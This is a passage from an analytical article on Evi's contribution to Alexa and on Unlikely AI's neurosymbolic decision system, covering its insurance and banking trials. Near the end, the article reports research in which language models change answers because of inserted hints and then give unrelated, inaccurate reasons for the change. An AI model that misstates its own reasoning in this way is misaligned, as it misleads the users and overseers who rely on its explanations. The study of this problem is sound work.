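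Amazon later extended what it had bought, addressing one of True Knowledge's main weaknesses, its missing facts. Around 2015, according to Weikum and colleagues, technology companies began collecting facts about less popular subjects, such as cocktails and yoga poses. A specialist could need several weeks to prepare the data for a single subject, so Amazon also developed Ceres, which extracts facts automatically from web pages with a regular layout. More than 90% of these facts were correct, compared with 43% for similar pages in an earlier Google project.

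Alexa had to play music, set timers and control lights as well as answer questions. Goldman (2024), in *How Amazon blew Alexa's shot to dominate AI*, describes the original Alexa as a collection of small machine learning models and thousands of hand-written rules that turned users' words into actions. True Knowledge's templates were also written by hand, but Goldman does not link Alexa's rules to Evi.

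The table shows where the main parts of the early Alexa came from.

| Part | Main origin |
|---|---|
| Speaker | Lab126, Amazon's hardware subsidiary |
| Speech recognition | Amazon's speech team, including scientists from Yap |
| Answers to factual questions | Evi, with later additions by Amazon |
| Commands | Models and rules in Amazon's Alexa system |
| Voice | Ivona |

Evi therefore supplied the basis for an important part of Alexa, though not for all of it. Amazon featured this question-answering ability in its 2016 Super Bowl advertisement, in which the actor Alec Baldwin asked Alexa how many championships the American football player Dan Marino had won.

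Tunstall-Pedoe held a senior product role on the Alexa project and helped define and launch the assistant. The Echo went on sale in November 2014, and he left in February 2016, when more than a thousand people worked on Alexa. He told Business Insider that he could not reveal how Amazon had integrated Evi's technology, so his claim that Evi provided "much of" Alexa's AI is hard to check outside question answering.

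### Alexa+ and the older system

Evi's service was still running after its founder left Amazon. *A Deep Reinforcement Learning Chatbot* (2017) describes a chatbot that sent factual questions to evi.com. When Evi had no valid answer to the full question, the chatbot tried shorter phrases from it, starting with those that contained names. The developers of another chatbot, *Athena* (2020), used an Amazon knowledge graph about subjects such as films, music and books. They queried it through the "Alexa Information Query Language", but do not mention whether any of the graph came from Evi.

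By then, developers who added features to Alexa had to predict the phrases people would use and maintain long lists of them, a problem True Knowledge's users would have recognised. Language models seemed likely to remove this work.

Amazon demonstrated an Alexa based on a language model in September 2023, but it was not ready for release. Former employees told Goldman that it hallucinated and was unreliable at controlling other devices and services. Training it on data for one task could also make it worse at another, so improvements for music might harm its control of lights. One former manager thought Amazon would have to run the old and new systems side by side for a while, but he recalled that management's message was to "burn the bridge with the old Alexa AI model". An Amazon spokesperson said the former employees' information was dated.

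The new version, Alexa+, arrived in 2025. Amazon's chief technology officer, Werner Vogels, describes its design in *Alexa+ gets us a step closer to ambient interfaces* on All Things Distributed. Software sends each request to the most suitable language model in a group that includes Amazon's Nova and Anthropic's Claude. Developers give Alexa+ access to their services and no longer need to list phrases, because the models work out what the user wants. Vogels does not mention Evi or say whether Alexa+ still uses any part of Evi's knowledge base or reasoning system.

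## Founding Unlikely AI, the private years and the case for it

After leaving Amazon in 2016, Tunstall-Pedoe invested in and advised young AI companies. He told Turner (2022) in *One of the chief brains behind Amazon Alexa* that he had always expected to build another company or two of Evi's size.

Sources disagree about when Tunstall-Pedoe started Unlikely AI. *UNLIKELY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE LIMITED*, its entry at Companies House, the official British register, gives the incorporation date as 3 July 2018. Tunstall-Pedoe's website and Butcher (2024), in *Alexa co-creator gives first glimpse of Unlikely AI's tech strategy*, both say 2019. Smith (2024), in *William Tunstall-Pedoe sold his startup Evi to Amazon*, writes that he has been building the company since 2022, which is when its first large investment came in. The company therefore dates from 2018, but its research probably began in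 2019, the year to which Butcher dates the team's work on its technology.

Unlikely AI's registered office is in Cambridge, but this is only a legal address. Most press accounts call the company London-based, and Butcher says the staff are largely split between the two cities. TechRound reported that the company later opened a research lab in Holborn, central London, under Callum Hackett, an Oxford academic who works on linguistics and AI.

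The company's first product was Crossword Genius, which Turner dates to the COVID-19 pandemic. The app's App Store listing names Unlikely Artificial Intelligence Limited as the seller and carries a 2021 copyright notice. Users can photograph a crossword in a newspaper and ask Ross, the app's solver, for a hint, an explanation or the whole solution. Tunstall-Pedoe had been working on cryptic solvers since the 1990s, so the app is little guide to the company's new research.

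### Investors, directors and accounts

The jobs site Welcome to the Jungle lists a first round of $1.5 million from angel investors in October 2020. That date is consistent with the filings reproduced in kompany's *UNLIKELY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE LIMITED*, which include two notices of new shares at the end of the month.

In September 2022 the company announced a $20 million seed round led by Amadeus Capital Partners and Octopus Ventures. Turner also names Patrick Pichette, a former chief financial officer of Google, as an investor, and Smith adds Metaplanet, the investment firm of Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. Octopus had led True Knowledge's first venture capital round in 2008. Barak Berkowitz, who became chief executive of Evi in 2012, joined the board on 7 July 2022, the same day as Amelia Armour of Amadeus. Notices of new shares followed within two weeks, so investors had probably committed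 much of the money two months before the announcement. Octopus and Berkowitz knew Tunstall-Pedoe's record at first hand, so their return is good evidence of their confidence in him, but weaker evidence for the new method.

CompTrack's *UNLIKELY ARTIFICIAL INTELLIGENCE LIMITED*, a third-party summary of the company's filings, gives figures for the year to 30 November 2025. It needs some care, because the same page has a table with £142 million of revenue and 1,247 employees, which is plainly filler. The figures that look genuine are these:

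| Item | November 2025 | Change over the year |
|---|---|---|
| Employees | 39 | down 24 |
| Cash | £2.15 million | down £824,000 |
| Net assets | £3.99 million | down £876,000 |

The company had therefore lost more than a third of its staff. Wages for 39 people would normally cost far more than £876,000 a year, so other money must have come in, whether from customers, tax relief or investors. The summary has no genuine turnover figure to show which. The company raised another £332,000 from new shares that December. In June 2026 it appointed Rakesh Harji as chief operating officer and Graham French, an adviser to the company since 2023, as its new chief technology officer, according to a news report reprinted in Simplify's *Unlikely AI*.

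### Stealth and the patents

Tunstall-Pedoe told Bailey (2023), in *The 'Father of Alexa' isn't panicking about AI just yet*, that the company was "currently in stealth". Its name, app, funding and main investors were already public, but it was withholding its method, which he first described to the press as neurosymbolic in Butcher's article of July 2024. By then the company had about 60 full-time staff and had just hired Tom Mason, former chief technology officer of Stability AI, as its chief technology officer.

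Anyone who searched patent records could have learned more. *Computer implemented method for the automated analysis or use of data* (Tunstall-Pedoe, Curran and colleagues, 2024) goes back to a British filing of August 2020. Patent offices normally publish applications 18 months after the first filing, so a description was probably public by early 2022. A second group of patents goes back to filings between February 2022 and February 2023. One of those filings came three weeks after OpenAI released ChatGPT. It led to a patent whose title ends with "including use of a large language model" (Tunstall-Pedoe, Heywood and colleagues, 2024). The US patent office granted that patent in May 2024, two months before Butcher's article.

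Patent Leaderboard's *Issued Patents All Time* lists 36 US patents for Robert Heywood, an inventor on both. They probably cover far fewer separate inventions, since three issued on the same day in September 2025 share one title.

PatSnap's *Patent Drafting Analysis of Unlikely Artificial Intelligence Limited's LLM Fact-Checking* links another of the patents to checking the output of language models and to a "universal language". Amadeus Capital Partners' *Unlikely AI* describes this language, UL, as central to the company's work and as a highly expressive machine language that connects machine learning with symbolic systems.

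Tunstall-Pedoe explains the idea in a 2026 essay, *Breaking Through AI's Trust Ceiling*. Every symbol in UL stands for one thing, such as the River Thames or the legal concept of negligence, and keeps that meaning in every document and database. Symbols combine into statements, and each statement can include its sources, so a program can detect when two sources contradict each other.

True Knowledge also gave entities fixed identifiers and reasoned over them with general rules. But its facts were simple relations between pairs of entities, while UL is meant to express anything a human language can. For translation, True Knowledge relied heavily on templates that staff wrote by hand, whereas Tunstall-Pedoe expects language models to translate text into UL.

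Amadeus writes that the approach eliminates hallucinations and enables "completely reliable computing". Tunstall-Pedoe is more modest, writing that UL has a defined syntax and a reasoning engine that the company has run at scale, but that the full vision needs substantial further investment.

### How the system decides a claim

The company uses a narrower method than UL for its customers. Tunstall-Pedoe calls it STRIDE (Semantic TRanslation Into Deterministic Execution). A neural network converts a document into a structured form that captures its meaning. The company checks the result, and symbolic software then uses it to answer questions or make decisions. One such form is the Policy Tree, which sets out the logic of the rules in an insurance policy or a regulation.

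Suppose a home insurance policy covers burst pipes unless the home has been empty for more than 30 days. The system would work roughly like this:

1. A language model turns the clause into a rule that depends on two questions, whether a pipe burst and whether the home had been empty for more than 30 days.
2. Before anyone uses the rule, the company checks it against the policy and tries it on test cases.
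3. When a claim arrives, software answers the two questions from the file, with a language model's help where necessary. It can also answer "unknown".
4. The rule combines the answers. If a pipe burst and the home had been empty for too long, it rejects the claim and cites the clause. If an unknown answer could change the result, a person decides.

Another form, the Context Free Response, is a sentence that makes sense on its own and that the company has checked in advance. The system selects one and repeats it word for word, so it cannot invent a statement, but it may select one that does not answer the question.

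### From general intelligence to insurance claims

In September 2022, before he turned to insurance, Tunstall-Pedoe told Turner that "everyone is locked onto a path of machine learning with big neural networks". He thought it very unclear that this path would lead to a generally intelligent machine, and he called his own approach "contrarian". ChatGPT came out less than three months later.

In 2024 Tunstall-Pedoe described a "trustworthy" platform that combined generative AI with symbolic methods. Butcher called the company a foundation model maker, but Tunstall-Pedoe told Smith in September that it was not training a massive model and that he was glad to be out of that business. He could now get the large networks he had doubted from others and use them as a component. He also said he wanted to build a major independent British company instead of selling to an American one, as he had with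 Evi.

According to City AM's *Amazon Alexa inventor says most companies are getting AI wrong*, Unlikely AI planned a commercial launch for the second quarter of 2025. It announced its first public deployment, at SBS Insurance Services, in the last week of that quarter. Since then it has mostly presented itself as a supplier of dependable decisions to banks, insurers and accountants.

Tunstall-Pedoe returned to general intelligence in his 2026 essays, but saw a different obstacle to it. In *The Trust Ceiling* he accepts that neural networks keep improving as they grow, "a trend that has survived every prediction of its end". He now doubts that anyone will let them run a business while their errors are hard to predict or detect.

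### The SBS and Lloyds trials

The SBS pilot is the company's main evidence. According to the announcement, reprinted in Insurance Edge's *It's always good to test out AI by deploying it* (2025), the system automated 40% of the test claims with 99% accuracy, compared with about 52% for language models, and recorded the reasons for every decision.

The 99% applies only to the claims the system decided. Tom Fairey, the company's chief growth officer, told Insurance Times that it answers yes or no only when it is at least 99% certain and otherwise returns a don't-know answer. Out of 1,000 claims, it would decide 400, get about four of those wrong and leave 600 to people. This measure is usually called precision, and TechRound's *14. UnlikelyAI* (2026) uses that word in reporting a later figure of 50% of SBS's digital claims. It also reports that each claims handler now deals with 1.7 times as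 many claims.

The comparison with language models may not be fair. If they had to answer every claim, including the ambiguous ones that the company's system passed to people, their score would be lower. A better test would let them decline 60% of the claims too. The announcement also leaves out who determined the right answers and how many claims the test used. The number matters because if the system had decided 40 claims and got all of them right, its true error rate could still plausibly be as high as 7%.

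Lloyds Banking Group announced its trial in July 2025. According to Finextra, the bank planned a proof of concept in its Innovation Sandbox to test the system alongside its existing AI platforms. TechInformed noted that Lloyds had given no timeline for wider use. TechRound's profile later reported 94.9% accuracy and 98.1% precision on "a regulated financial task" for the bank, against 70.3% for OpenAI's GPT-5. The profile does not specify the task, the number of cases or the instructions GPT-5 received. OpenAI has since released much stronger models, so the reported gap is out of date even if the test was fair.

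### Why regulated firms might need rules

Tunstall-Pedoe's case for neurosymbolic AI depends on four claims:

- Regulated firms need decisions that are consistent and that they can explain.
- Language models cannot guarantee such decisions on their own.
- Symbolic reasoning can.
- Software can translate ordinary language into symbols reliably enough.

An obvious reply to the first is that insurers already use reviews, audits and appeals to manage human mistakes and disagreements, and could do the same with AI. Tunstall-Pedoe answers in *The Trust Ceiling* that these checks work because human errors are fairly predictable. People struggle most with hard cases, often know when a case is beyond their ability, and can be questioned about what they did. A neural network may handle a difficult claim well and then fail on one that looks trivial, so an auditor does not know which claims to check.

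This argument is good on where to look for errors but weaker on explanations, since people also justify decisions after the fact, and firms accept that. Consistency matters to a customer whose claim was rejected when a neighbour's identical claim was accepted, but a firm might reasonably prefer a system that is usually right and occasionally inconsistent to one that applies a bad rule to everybody.

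The company also commissioned a survey of 1,000 decision-makers to measure demand. Quinn reports that 99% said their staff regularly check what language models produce. That shows caution, but people would also check the output of a system that was nearly always right until they learned to trust it.

### What language models can do alone

The company has some evidence of its own that language models are inconsistent. In 2025 it gave several models identical insurance claims, and the share they marked as covered ranged from 8% to 46%. The same model changed its answer about one time in ten.

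Tunstall-Pedoe himself raises the best objection, that models keep improving and their error rate may fall so low that nobody cares. He had been less careful in an interview with Maddyness, where he said the flaws of language models "won't simply improve over time". They have improved, as he acknowledges in *The Trust Ceiling*, and even the cryptic crosswords of his company's first product are now easy for a language model.

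His 2022 doubt about the abilities of large neural networks also looks wrong now. In 2025, as he acknowledges in *Breaking Through AI's Trust Ceiling*, general-purpose models reasoning in natural language reached gold-medal standard on problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school students. This is strong evidence against the idea that this line of research was heading for a dead end, though it does not settle whether such systems are generally intelligent. Tunstall-Pedoe points out that independent experts had to verify every line of the solutions, and that no business can have an examiner check every answer.

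Consistency is a harder test than accuracy on a single try. If a model were right 98% of the time and its mistakes were random, it would assess the same insurance claim correctly five times in a row only about 90% of the time. An insurer that receives thousands of similar claims would care more about the second figure.

Explanations are a separate problem, because a model that gives the right answer may still give the wrong reason for it. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial hints into the written reasoning of three models, which reliably changed their answers. Asked to explain the change, the models failed to mention the most extreme hints more than 90% of the time and gave unrelated reasons instead. Tunstall-Pedoe calls such explanations "stories told after the fact". That description fits the models' replies, but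 it doesn't fully fit their written reasoning, which did influence the answers.

Readers cannot easily tell a true explanation of a model's answer from a false one. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026), participants rated a model's actual reasoning as helpful for understanding its answer in only 56.5% of cases. They gave the highest ratings to explanations that the researchers had generated separately, with no connection to how the model reached its answer. A regulator who asks only for a clear and convincing explanation could therefore get a false one.

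### What rules can guarantee

A symbolic program applies the same rules to the same facts every time, and its record of the steps is the actual reasoning. This guarantees only the step from facts to decision. If the Policy Tree for burst pipes left out an exception for homes with the water turned off, the system would wrongly reject every such claim and give a clear explanation each time. A faulty rule repeats the same error until somebody notices, whereas a language model's errors tend to vary. Tunstall-Pedoe responds that staff can find the faulty rule, correct it once and know that it will stay corrected, which is harder with a neural network.

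Some policies also contain terms such as "reasonable care" that no list of facts fully defines. Either someone decides in advance what counts, which makes the rule rigid, or the system refers each case to a language model or a person. Tunstall-Pedoe describes this as a choice the designer can adjust. Such terms also limit how much of the decision the rules can guarantee.

Mathematics shows how useful symbolic methods can be. Tunstall-Pedoe's example is AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system for geometry problems. Its neural network proposes constructions and a symbolic engine derives every step of the proof, so the system may fail to find a proof but cannot produce an invalid one. With Lean, a program that checks every step of a proof by fixed rules, an AI can find the whole argument, and a mathematician who trusts Lean does not have to trust the AI. That gives the neural network a much larger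 role than Tunstall-Pedoe wants, since he puts symbolic reasoning at the core and neural networks at the edges. Lean also cannot check whether a formal statement means what mathematicians intended, so people have to check that themselves.

### Translating language into symbols

The same difficulty is the most serious one for Unlikely AI. A neural network has to turn the policy into rules and the claim into facts, so it may make its mistakes earlier instead of avoiding them. Tunstall-Pedoe raises this objection too. He replies that the company translates a policy once and uses the result for thousands of claims, so checking the translation thoroughly is worth the effort. He also says a Policy Tree is easier to check than ordinary program code, because its parts correspond to parts of the original document.

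This works well for the policy, which stays the same for months or years, but less well for the claims, because each one is new. Suppose a customer writes, "We got back from six weeks in Spain and found that a pipe had burst." A language model might conclude that the home had been empty for more than 30 days. But the customer's son may have been living there, so the right answer is "unknown". The explanation would make the mistake easy to find, but only if someone checked it.

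Small errors of this kind add up, as they did when True Knowledge combined several facts. If a decision depends on five facts and their errors are independent, the system has to get each fact right about 99.8% of the time to get the whole decision right 99% of the time.

True Knowledge kept the facts it took from web text accurate by discarding nearly all the sentences it processed. Similarly, the SBS system reached 99% accuracy by leaving more than half of the claims to people. The translation premise is therefore easier to believe for a system that may decline to answer than for one that has to handle every case.

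Language models have made the task easier. True Knowledge failed on most everyday questions, partly because staff had to anticipate the wording, whereas a modern model can handle almost any phrasing. Checking the meaning is still hard, as it was for the cryptic-clue verifier that Chatterjee examined. The published SBS and Lloyds results do not separate translation errors from other errors, so they cannot show how well Unlikely AI has solved this problem.

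As models get better at translating a policy into rules, they probably also get better at applying the policy directly, so an insurer gains less from the rules. The insurer can still check the translation once and reuse it, which helps a lot when a policy covers 10,000 claims but little when someone asks a question only once.

UL would lack much of that advantage. Tunstall-Pedoe wants every conversation, document and observation to be able to add permanent knowledge that all systems share, and nobody could check so much material as carefully as a single insurance policy. A mistranslated sentence would then be available to every program that used the language. The recorded sources would help someone trace the mistake, but only after they had reason to suspect it.
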